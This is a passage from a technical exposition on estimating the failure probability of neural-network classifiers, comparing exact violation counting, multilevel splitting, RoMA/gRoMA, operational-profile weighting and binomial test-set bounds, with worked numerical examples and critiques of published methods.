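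The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In the two-input example, each round halves the gap between the limits but doubles the number of undecided boxes. Narrowing the gap to 10⁻⁹ takes 29 rounds and leaves about 270 million undecided boxes. With n inputs, the undecided boxes lie along a boundary of n − 1 dimensions, so halving their sides multiplies their number by up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. This factor is 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and has about 1.3 million digits for an image with 4.32 million pixel values. Choosing carefully which input to cut helps when only a few inputs matter, but in a photograph many do.

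The time needed for an exact count grows quickly with the number of inputs. Marzari and colleagues counted violations in networks with two hidden layers of 32 nodes. With two inputs, the count took between 196 and 234 minutes, and with five it had not finished after 24 hours. A later implementation by Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, finished the five-input networks in 44 to 62 minutes but failed on one with ten. A method that is fast for every network is unlikely, since Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. Even deciding whether any violation exists is NP-complete, and no known method does that quickly in every case.

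Marzari and colleagues therefore offer an approximate method, CountingProVe. It draws a sample of violating inputs and cuts the region at their median, so that each part holds about half of the violations. It keeps one part at random and repeats this until an exact counter can finish what is left, then scales the count up to the whole region. It lowers each estimate slightly and keeps the smallest of 350 repetitions, so the chance of overstating V is less than 1%. Applying the method to the safe inputs gives an upper limit on V. Each ACAS Xu network took about four hours, and the intervals were 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide.

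More recent methods also approximate instead of counting exactly. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) estimates the proportion of inputs that meet a specification, and extends an earlier tool to image networks in which a sticker or a patch of light covers part of the picture. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes the unsafe set with a small number of regions, and gives high-confidence guarantees on how much of these regions is unsafe and how much of the unsafe set they cover. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses such approximate regions only to help select training examples, and a formal verifier still has to provide the final guarantee.

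### Plain random sampling

Sampling estimates V without using boxes. The assessor draws N inputs from the stated distribution, runs the network on each and counts the number k that break the property. The estimate of V is k/N. Its accuracy depends on N and V but not on the number of pixels.

For small V, the relative standard error is about 1/√(N·V), so an estimate good to about 10% needs roughly 100/V inputs, which is 2,000 if V is 0.05 and 10¹¹ if V is 10⁻⁹. With far fewer inputs, the sample will probably contain no errors, and the assessor can report only an upper confidence bound.

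Webb and colleagues tested plain sampling on a small network with six inputs that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of its 500 test properties can be violated. Sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs took about three minutes per property and found no violation for eight of the 172. On an image network with two million parameters, five million samples took about an hour. At that speed, drawing 10¹¹ samples from the neighbourhood of a single photograph would take 20,000 hours, more than two years.

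### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, a method from the early 1950s for simulating rare events, replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score s(x) that measures how close the network is to breaking the property. For an image classifier, Webb and colleagues define s(x) as the highest class score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. The classifier is right when s(x) is negative, and the property fails when s(x) is zero or more.

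With 10,000 samples, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the stated distribution and calculate s for each. Set a level L₁ that the top 1,000 reach, so that the probability of reaching L₁ is about 0.1.
2. Discard the other 9,000 inputs. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by a long series of small random steps, and cancel any step that would leave the region or take s below L₁. The copies spread out over the part of the region where s is at least L₁. (If the distribution is not uniform, the program also rejects some steps towards less likely inputs.)
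4. Set L₂ at the score that the top 1,000 of these new inputs reach, and continue in the same way until the level arrives at zero.

If zero is the ninth level, the probabilities multiply:

Let s be a score that is at least 0 exactly when the network errs, and let L₁ < … < L₈ < 0 be intermediate levels. For inputs drawn uniformly at random, the fraction V of input space where the network errs is the product of nine probabilities, each about 0.1: V = Pr(s ≥ L₁) · Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₈) ≈ 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

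With 1,000 steps per copy, the setting Webb and colleagues used, the eight rounds of moves need about 80 million runs of the network. If the samples were independent, each factor would have a relative error of 3% and the product about 9%. Plain sampling would need more than 10¹¹ runs to reach a 9% error. In practice the copies are not fully independent, so the real error is somewhat larger.

On the trajectory network, the method found violations for all 172 properties, including the eight that plain sampling had missed. A typical run took three seconds. Its estimates matched those from plain sampling where violations were common enough for plain sampling to work, and they also matched on the two-million-parameter network.

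If V is exactly zero, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. In one experiment with handwritten digits, this minimum was exp(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A positive estimate comes with actual inputs that break the property, which proves that it can fail, but an estimate of zero does not prove that the property always holds. The method depends on s rising as the copies approach the errors. If a small error region is surrounded by inputs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, the copies will move toward higher values of s elsewhere and may never find it. The checks against plain sampling cannot rule this out, since plain sampling would miss such a region too.

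V also applies only to the region the assessor chose. In the digit experiment, developers trained a network to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its resistance to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of training.

### RoMA and gRoMA

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates V by fitting a normal curve to only thousands of samples. *RoMA* (2021) describes a program that makes random changes to one photograph, runs the network on each changed version and records the highest score that any wrong class receives. The program then uses the Anderson–Darling test, which gives particular weight to the extremes, to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, it rescales them with a power function, the Box–Cox transformation, and tests again. If the scores pass, the estimate of V is the area under the normal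 curve beyond a threshold, such as a wrong-class score of 60%. In one example with 10,000 changed images, the network was right with probability 95.91%, which makes V about 4.1%.

With 10,000 samples, the normal curve lets RoMA report probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Suppose the wrong-class scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A threshold of 0.60 lies five standard deviations above the mean, so the curve gives V ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷, although no sample came near the threshold. RoMA extrapolates this estimate of the far tail from samples in the middle of the distribution. If one change in 100,000 triggers a quite different response that pushes the score past the threshold, the true V is at least 10⁻⁵, about 35 times higher. A sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such case, and the normality test would then pass.

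gRoMA extends the method from one photograph to a whole class. It applies RoMA to a random selection of correctly classified images and averages the results. In *gRoMA* (2023), an average over 100 images per class gave scores between 99.52% (cats and ships) and 99.91% (aeroplanes) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an error margin for the average. If each score lies between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n scores exceeds the true mean by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). With 100 images and 99% confidence, t is about 0.15, or 15 percentage points, which is much larger than the differences between the classes. gRoMA narrows the margin by assuming that the scores lie within five standard deviations of their mean, and it justifies this assumption with another normality test.

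In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing official certificates on these tools. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of input changes, and the developer would have to show that gRoMA's upper bound is below the limit. They illustrate this with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹, and note that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many images are needed. With 99% confidence and t = 10⁻⁹, n must be at least ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Even if all the scores lay within one percentage point of each other, the inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ images. The braking example contains no measured failure rate, and Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept that still needs full validation on a real system.

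### How RoMA compares with exact counting

Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with exact counting on two groups of networks. For six small synthetic networks with two or five inputs, the exact count finished, and RoMA's estimates differed from it by 0.06 to 1.0 percentage points. Two published exact counts for one of these networks also differ slightly, with Marzari and colleagues reporting 55.22% and Levy and colleagues 55.44%. RoMA took about eight minutes per network. The exact count took between three and a half minutes and about an hour, and was faster than RoMA on two of the six.

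The other group consisted of five ACAS Xu networks. RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes on each, while the exact count had not finished after 24 hours on any of them, so there is no exact value to compare RoMA's results with. Levy and Perl's summary of the study suggests that RoMA came within 1% on ACAS Xu networks, but the original results show this only for the synthetic ones. Marzari and colleagues had applied CountingProVe to the same property on the same five networks, which allows a partial check.

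| ACAS Xu network | V according to RoMA | CountingProVe's interval for V |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.82% | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.76% | 1.23% to 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 1.04% | 0.74% to 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.91% | 1.67% to 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.79% | 2.35% to 5.22% |

All five estimates fall inside the intervals, near the lower end. This is reassuring, but the intervals are too wide to confirm that the estimates are accurate to within one percentage point.

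Accuracy to within one percentage point is also too coarse for a safety target. If V is 10⁻⁶, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still lie within a tenth of a percentage point. The six networks with exact counts had violation volumes between about 10% and 95%, where plain sampling gives a good answer with a few thousand inputs and the normal curve is unnecessary. The comparison did not test RoMA on rare violations, where its curve matters. RoMA also underestimated V on four of the six networks, which is the dangerous direction for safety.

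Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on a fixed language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of the test sentences in one version of the model and 75% in another. When they simulated typing errors by swapping single letters, the distribution was not normal even after the Box–Cox transformation. Even so, RoMA estimated from 500 sentences that the two versions were 94.44% and 93.94% correct, close to the 94.61% and 93.84% found by testing every possible single-letter error.

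Levy and Perl do not treat this agreement as sufficient. They write that without a normal distribution, the formal guarantee no longer holds and the tool cannot certify the system. They suggest either changing the range of input changes until the scores are normal again, or testing every input in a small range. Exhaustive testing is sound where it is feasible. Narrowing the range is riskier, because the assessor then selects the conditions under which the network behaves smoothly. If the scores are normal in fog but not in glare, a certificate for fog does not cover glare, which the car will still encounter. Levy and Perl want the certificate to flag the uncovered conditions, and they accept that an important application may need full coverage.

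### Volume and the distance to the nearest error

V measures how much of a region the network misclassifies, but not how far a correctly classified image is from the nearest misclassified one. V is the relevant measure for camera noise, because noise is not directed toward errors. The distance matters for an attacker, who looks for the smallest change that produces an error, however rare errors are.

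Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the two. They add random noise to a photograph, with standard deviation σ in each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and a fraction μ of the noisy images is wrong, the distance from the photograph to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

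where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and distance is the ordinary straight-line distance in pixel space. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, d is about 0.23. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but it does determine how far away the noisy images are, which is about σ√n for n pixel values. In CIFAR-10 images, n is 3,072 and the noisy images lie about 5.54 away. Noise of that size causes an error one time in a hundred, while a chosen change more than 20 times smaller causes one every time.

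Reducing the error volume increases the distance to the nearest error surprisingly little. For μ = 10⁻⁹, the same formula gives d ≈ 0.60, so reducing the volume by a factor of ten million increases the distance by less than a factor of three. The nearest error is still nine times closer than a typical noisy image.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that distances to the boundary in several image networks were close to what the formula predicts. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 to one large photograph of a panda caused a particular wrong answer in 0.1% of cases, at a typical distance of 31.4 from the original. A deliberate search found the same wrong answer at a distance of 0.189 and a different one at 0.024.

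For any network, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a fraction μ of the noisy images is wrong (with μ below one half), then at least half of all the noisy images lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The distance to an error is greatest when the error region has a flat boundary, and smaller when the same total volume is scattered in specks. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for inputs on the surface of a sphere and finds that trained networks, including one with 29 million parameters, come close to the theoretical best. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the link between error volume and distance to other distributions in which most of the probability lies near any sufficiently large set.

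It is less clear how far these theorems apply to photographs. They need an exactly specified distribution, and Ford and colleagues note that such proofs typically use simplified "toy" distributions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews a result that adversarial examples become almost unavoidable as the number of pixels grows, if a density term stays bounded. Photographs are concentrated in small parts of pixel space, so this condition may not hold for them. Measurements on real networks are therefore better evidence that a small V and a nearby error occur together.

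A low probability of error under random noise does not protect a network against an attacker. If V is 10⁻⁹, random noise needs a billion attempts on average to cause an error. An attacker with access to the network can use the slope of its scores to change the pixels slightly, step by step, towards the wrong class. Ford and colleagues used 200 such steps per image. Multilevel splitting also uses the scores to move towards errors, and it produces inputs that cause them as a by-product. Because the weights are frozen, an input that causes an error once will do so every time, so an attacker who reuses it always succeeds, even though V is still 10⁻⁹.

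Physical conditions make attacks harder by limiting which inputs an attacker can produce. The attacker may control only a sticker on a sign, and changes in light and viewing angle alter the pixels that reach the network. V does not measure this limit. A formal proof that a region contains no violation, however, covers attackers who must stay within that region. Webb and colleagues warn that their method may not be appropriate against an effective adversary, because the violating inputs may form a set of probability zero. Levy and Perl make no claim about deliberate attacks.

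### Why raw volume misleads

Even without an attacker, V can be far from the probability of failure in use, because photographs fill almost none of pixel space. There are about 10^10,400,000 possible images with 4.32 million pixel values, and nearly all of them look like the static on an untuned television. A billion cameras taking 30 pictures a second for ten billion years would produce about 10²⁸ images. A detector could therefore misclassify every photograph that any camera will ever take and still have a violation volume, over the whole of pixel space, of practically zero, while a detector that was right on every photograph and wrong on all the static would have a V of almost 1.

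Staying close to a real photograph reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose R allows each of the 4.32 million values to change by up to 8 grey levels out of 255, and the program draws each change independently. The changes mostly cancel out, so the average brightness shifts by only about 0.002 grey levels. A thin cloud that darkens the whole picture by three grey levels also stays inside R, but random draws will practically never produce it. If the detector misses the sign whenever the picture darkens in this way, V is still close to zero, although such clouds may be common. Levy and colleagues justify random changes with the example of a scratched camera lens, but a scratch alters neighbouring pixels together.

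The same mismatch can occur with only two inputs. Suppose a system takes two readings, each between 0 and 1, and is wrong only in a square patch with sides of 0.01. The patch has an area of 10⁻⁴, so V = 10⁻⁴ under a uniform distribution. If the readings fall in that patch 5% of the time, then p = 0.05, which is 500 times V. Conversely, an error region covering half the input space would add nothing to p if the readings never fell in it.

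The programs for measuring V can use other distributions if someone supplies them. The program by Boetius and colleagues needs a formula for the probability of any box, and multilevel splitting needs a distribution that a program can sample. Engineers could estimate such a distribution for the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network from recorded flights, but nobody has a formula for the images from a camera on a public road.

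## Weighting input regions by how often they occur

Without a formula for camera images, an engineer can still estimate how often broad groups of them occur. Suppose the engineer divides the input space into regions that do not overlap and that together contain every input. The weight wᵢ of region i is the probability that the next input comes from it. The error share eᵢ is the probability that the network is wrong on an input from that region. Then

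p = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ.

This is the definition of p with its terms grouped by region. For example, a sign detector might have three regions:

| Region | Weight | Error share | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.90 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rain or dusk | 0.09 | 10⁻³ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Low sun on a wet road | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The contributions add up to p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴, more than 80% of which comes from low sun, the rarest region. Halving the error share in low sun would lower p by 42%, compared with less than 1% for clear daylight. The unweighted average of the three error shares is 0.017, about 28 times p.

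On a rainy coast with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the same error shares give p ≈ 0.010, about 17 times higher, if the images within each region look alike at both sites.

### Cells with a single right answer

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) turned the weighted sum into a procedure for trained networks. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), from the same group centred on the University of Liverpool, extended it to larger problems. Their running example is a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. The network sorts points, each a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The assessor has to give an upper limit on the probability that the network misclassifies the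 next point.

The group divides the square into cells small enough that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, the assessor finds the smallest distance between collected points with different labels, called the separation distance r, which is 0.004013. Cells with sides of 0.004 are just smaller than this, and 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them cover the square. The group assumes that every real classification problem has such a distance, based on an earlier finding that r in several image collections was three to seven times larger than the pixel changes researchers usually test.

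A larger dataset may contain a closer pair of points, so r tends to shrink as data accumulate. Dong and colleagues also tested two synthetic problems, one with sparse data (r = 0.0044) and one with dense data (r = 0.0020), which needed 250,000 cells. They suggest monitoring r in service and dividing the space again when it changes significantly. No value of r is small enough for ambiguous images, such as the grey shape that may be a sign or a dustbin.

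Each cell then takes the label of the collected points inside it. If those points have different labels, the assessor cautiously sets the cell's error share to 1. If the cell contains no collected points, the assessor runs the network on random points from the cell and takes the majority answer as the true label.

The majority vote is the weakest step in the method because it assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority label is wrong too, and the method estimates the cell's error share as zero. The method therefore misses large, solid error regions, which an unforeseen condition such as low sun on wet tarmac is likely to produce. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a network has such "failure regions", and they suggest paying people to label inputs there, but someone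 would have to find the regions first.

### From error shares to an upper bound

The program uses plain random sampling, or multilevel splitting for images, to estimate the share of a cell's inputs that the classifier labels differently from the cell's label. It assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed inside the cell.

The weights come from *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bump on each recorded input and adds the bumps into a smooth surface. A cell's weight is the height of the surface at its centre times the cell's area, here 0.000016. To estimate the uncertainty in the height, the program repeatedly resamples the dataset at random with replacement and refits the surface.

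The width of the bumps determines how much detail the surface can show. For the running example, an automatic search chose a width of 0.2, which is 50 times the side of a cell. If 5% of inputs fell in a patch with sides of 0.01 and the rest were uniform over the square, bumps of that width would give the patch an estimated weight of about 10⁻⁴ instead of 0.05. The search might choose narrower bumps for such data, but narrow bumps need many more recorded inputs to give a stable surface.

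The uncertainties in the weights and the error shares both affect the result. If V[…] is the variance of an estimate and all the estimates are independent, then

V[p] = Σᵢ ( eᵢ²·V[wᵢ] + wᵢ²·V[eᵢ] + V[wᵢ]·V[eᵢ] ),

and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is p + 1.96·√V[p].

Suppose 25 of 2,500 recorded images showed low sun on a wet road, and the network was wrong on 50 of 1,000 test images from that region. The weight is then 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.002, and the error share is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.007. The three terms of the formula are 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, 0.48 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 × 10⁻⁸. If the other two regions add no uncertainty, √V[p] is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the upper bound is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. Two thirds of the variance comes from the weight, so recording more traffic would reduce the uncertainty more than testing the network further.

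The formula has two weaknesses that make the bound too low. One is the independence assumption. Neighbouring cells get their weights from the same bumps, so if one weight is too high, the next probably is too. If 100 equal cells all have the same error, the standard error of their sum is ten times what the formula gives. The group concedes that independence is hard to justify in practice and says it assumed it largely to keep the mathematics manageable.

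The other weakness appears when a cell's sample contains no errors. The estimated error share and its variance are then both zero, as if the network were known never to be wrong there. In the daylight region, where the error share is 10⁻⁵, a sample of 1,000 test images would have a 99% chance of containing no errors.

### Results on small problems

The table gives the group's results as percentages. The figures for images come from Zhao and colleagues. The third column gives the average error share when all cells count equally.

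| Problem | Error on test data | Unweighted average over cells | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35 | 10.66 | 3.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53 | 23.81 | 23.44 |

In the Siemens example, weighting raises the estimate of p above the unweighted average because the network's errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. At 0.04 seconds per cell, all 62,500 cells take about 42 minutes.

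On the three small problems, the estimate of p is lower than the test error, and on the sparse one it is almost ten times lower. The group takes this as a sign that the networks are robust. However, the method assumes that the collected data are a random sample from the operational profile. If the test data came from the same profile, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of p, and a tenfold gap is too large to attribute to robustness. The majority vote probably explains much of the gap, since it hides errors in cells without data. The gap is much smaller on the dense problem, which fits this explanation. Wide bumps or a small test set may also contribute.

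The published upper bounds may also be too low. For the Siemens example, Zhao and colleagues report an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. This bound adds 1.96 times the variance to the estimate, but their formula uses the square root of the variance. If the variance is correct, the bound should be about 0.009, nearly twice as high. If the variance column contains standard errors, the bound is correct and the column is mislabelled.

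### Images: too many cells to visit

An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values. Dividing the range of each value into only four steps gives 4⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10⁴⁷², which is too many to examine. The group therefore trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. It used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the operational profile in this compressed space.

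Zhao and colleagues also divided the compressed space into cells, ranked the cells by weight and tested only the heaviest ones. They tested 170,000 cells for MNIST, which takes about 20 hours at 0.43 seconds per cell, and 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10, which takes about 43 hours. For each cell, they measured the error rate on slightly altered versions of images from that cell.

Zhao and colleagues propose testing enough cells to cover a set share of the weight, such as 99%, and giving the untested cells either the worst possible error share, 1, or the average of the tested cells. In the three-region example, a 99% cut-off leaves out only the low-sun region. The worst case gives a p of about 0.010, which is 17 times too high, and the average gives about 10⁻⁴, which is six times too low. The worst case is safe, but using it to show that a network meets a strict target such as 10⁻⁶ would require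 the tested cells to cover more than 99.9999% of the weight.

Dong and colleagues replace the ranking with random selection. They draw k of the collected images at random, measure the error share in a small neighbourhood of each one, and average the results, weighting each image by its estimated frequency. This avoids the cut-off, but if the collected images are a random sample from the operational profile, common conditions already appear more often among them, and the weighting counts their frequency a second time.

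Suppose the three regions have equal size and the dataset contains 9,000, 900 and 100 images from them. An unweighted average over randomly chosen images would have an expected value of p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴. Also weighting each image by its region's frequency gives about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 23 times too low. The weighting is correct for a dataset that covers the input space evenly, but even coverage contradicts the assumption behind the density estimate.

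On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues' estimate of p is 23%, far above the test error of 8.5%, because the network misclassifies many altered copies of images that it classifies correctly. Which figure is closer to the error probability in use depends on whether real cameras produce such alterations. In the later paper, Dong and colleagues let each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with all changes equally likely. A passing cloud or a scratched lens does not alter pixels this way. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that natural variations such as lighting may follow other distributions and say that a safety case would have to justify the uniform one.

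Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two vehicles. One was a simulated underwater robot, whose detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. An autoencoder compressed each 256 × 256 colour image into eight numbers. Training the detector on deliberately disturbed images lowered the estimate of p.

The other was a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. The same kind of training lowered its mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that training for robustness can make a detector less reliable if it loses too much accuracy on ordinary images. Both vehicles were research platforms, and the estimates cover only classification, not how accurately the detector locates an object, how quickly it responds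 or whether it keeps track of the object.

### Estimating the operational profile

All of these estimates depend on data that represent how people will use the system, and training sets seldom do. Developers usually balance them so that the network learns every class well. If the three regions each supplied a third of the images, an assessor who treated the dataset as the operational profile would calculate p = 0.017 instead of 6 × 10⁻⁴. If the dataset contained a smaller share of difficult images than the road does, the assessor would underestimate p, which is the more dangerous error.

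Dong and colleagues point out that the data for the profile do not need labels, so a camera can simply record a million images on its ordinary routes. They suggest combining such recordings with data from earlier products, simulations and expert judgement about which conditions are over- or under-represented. The system could also update the estimate in service, with a program that detects sudden changes.

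Unlabelled recordings solve the cost problem, but estimating a density in many dimensions remains difficult. With the best bump width, the mean squared error of a kernel density estimate is roughly proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of recorded inputs and d the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions, 8 times as much in eight and 32 times as much in sixteen. No practical amount of data would be enough for the 196,608 pixel values of the underwater robot's camera, so the group had to compress the images.

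The autoencoder discards information when it compresses an image, and the assessor does not directly control what it keeps. In the underwater study, the rebuilt images preserved the objects but blurred what Dong and colleagues call "the less important background". For a road camera, the background includes glare on wet tarmac. If the compressed numbers do not represent the glare, images with and without it fall in the same region, and the profile cannot weight them separately. The total could still be right if the test images in that region contained the usual share of glare, but the weights would no longer show where the errors come from.

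Broad regions that a person chooses, such as "low sun on a wet road", need far less data because an engineer can count how often each one occurs. But the error rate varies within a broad region, so the test images have to represent the mix of inputs inside it.

### Classes drawn by the network itself

A group at the University of Bremen uses the network's outputs to divide the input space. Its example is a camera that detects obstacles ahead of driverless freight trains, where the dangerous error is missing an obstacle. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) describe the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, and Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop it further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

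A *classification cluster* is a set of images to which the network gives the same answer, such as "obstacle". Gleirscher and colleagues divide each cluster into *equivalence classes*. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's output. For example, a photograph of a lorry on the track might be in the same class as one of a van. A photograph of a fallen tree would be in a different class if every gradual change from lorry to tree passed through images that the network classifies as empty track.

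To find the classes, Gleirscher and colleagues approximate each layer of the network by a smooth function and follow paths along which the final output does not change. Peleska and colleagues simplify the mathematics and work with the network's actual layers. Their program also identifies classes during the statistical test, so nobody has to list them all beforehand.

Unlike a Liverpool cell, an equivalence class contains no missed obstacles, because the network reports an obstacle for every image in it. Missed obstacles are images of real obstacles that lie outside all the classes, and the residual error probability is the probability that an obstacle on the track produces such an image. Gleirscher and colleagues reject estimating it simply by counting misses in a random sample, because small probabilities require very large samples.

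Their alternative starts from the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to get every card in a series. If a draw produces class i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws until every one of ℓ classes has appeared is

E = ∫₀^∞ ( 1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) · (1 − e^(−p₂x)) · … · (1 − e^(−p_ℓ x)) ) dx.

For three equally likely classes, E, the expected number of independent draws needed to see every class at least once, is 5.5. For classes with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, it is about 101, mainly because the rarest class takes 100 draws on average to appear.

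In a verification run, testers draw independent images from a large collection of obstacle photographs until every known class has appeared at least once. If a substantial number of the images do not fit any known class, the developers retrain the network on a larger set of examples, determine its new classes and start again. Peleska and colleagues use the test results to estimate the probability of each class, and from these probabilities they estimate the probability that training missed a class, with an upper confidence limit.

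Seeing every known class gives little evidence about an unknown class that is much rarer. Suppose that, in the example with three unequal classes, one obstacle image in 10,000 lies outside all of them. There is then a 99% chance that 101 draws contain no such image. Testers need tens of thousands of draws to detect the unknown class reliably, however many classes they know. A smaller sample can be enough only if they also make an assumption about how rare an overlooked class can be, which the safety argument would have to defend.

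The classes provide evidence about coverage. Peleska and colleagues argue that testers must consider the network's internal structure to show that their tests have exercised it comprehensively. This evidence is strongest when the network has many classes, because if all the images it classifies as obstacles formed one connected region, a single photograph would cover it. A class can also have holes, where the network misses an obstacle in an image that differs only slightly from one in the class. Peleska and colleagues advise checking for such cases before starting the statistical test, because a failed test means retraining the network and repeating the runs.

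The Bremen group tried its network analysis on an MNIST digit classifier. In December 2023, Peleska and colleagues wrote that no public collection of railway obstacle images existed, and they left a realistic trial for later. Testers also lack the operational profile, since nobody has measured how often trains meet lorries, fallen trees or cattle. The group calculates the hazard rate of its redundant railway design using assumed probabilities of a miss, such as 0.04 per channel. It notes that published error rates for image recognition were not below 0.02.

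## What a test set can show about rare errors

The most direct way to estimate p is to draw inputs at random from the operational profile, run the network on them and count the errors. This needs no cells, density estimates or equivalence classes. But when errors are rare, the network may make none on the test set. An engineer who sees no errors in 1,000 images cannot conclude that p is zero, and needs to know how large p could still be.

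### Counting errors in a random sample

Suppose the n test inputs are independent draws from the profile. Each one falls in the error region with probability p, so the number of errors K follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n inputs. With p = 10⁻³ and n = 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A clean test of that size is therefore quite likely even if the network is wrong on one image in a thousand.

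To find an upper confidence bound, the engineer first chooses δ, the accepted chance that the bound is too low, such as 0.05. The bound p_U is the largest value of p that would still produce k or fewer errors with probability δ:

Pr(K = 0) + Pr(K = 1) + … + Pr(K = k) = δ, calculated with p = p_U.

Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. If the test shows no errors, only one term remains, (1 − p_U)ⁿ = δ, and for small p_U the solution is very nearly

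p_U = ln(1/δ)/n, or n = ln(1/δ)/p_U.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so n, the number of images that must be tested without an error, is about 3/p. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁴ takes 29,956 images. Raising the confidence to 99.99% roughly triples the number to 92,000. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁵ takes ten times as many images at either confidence level.

A network that meets the target can still fail such a test. If its true p is 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the target, it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 images. A larger test that allows a few errors reduces this risk without weakening the bound. Passing any test in the table establishes p < 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence.

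| Errors allowed | Images needed | Chance that a network with p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 98% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 99.9% |

The engineer has to choose the row before the test. If they plan for zero errors, see one, and then extend the test to 47,400 images, the total chance of accepting a bad network exceeds 5%.

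Kläs and colleagues apply the general bound to their stop-sign component, with a target miss rate of 0.002 and a confidence of 99.99%. On 100,000 images of stop signs, a component at the target would miss 200 signs on average. To pass, a component must miss fewer than 149.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality asks for so much more

gRoMA gets its error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that the true mean exceeds the average observed over n images by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). For a test without errors and a target of 10⁻⁴, t is 10⁻⁴. Reaching 95% confidence then takes n = ln(20)/(2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 150 million images, which is 5,000 times as many as the exact bound requires.

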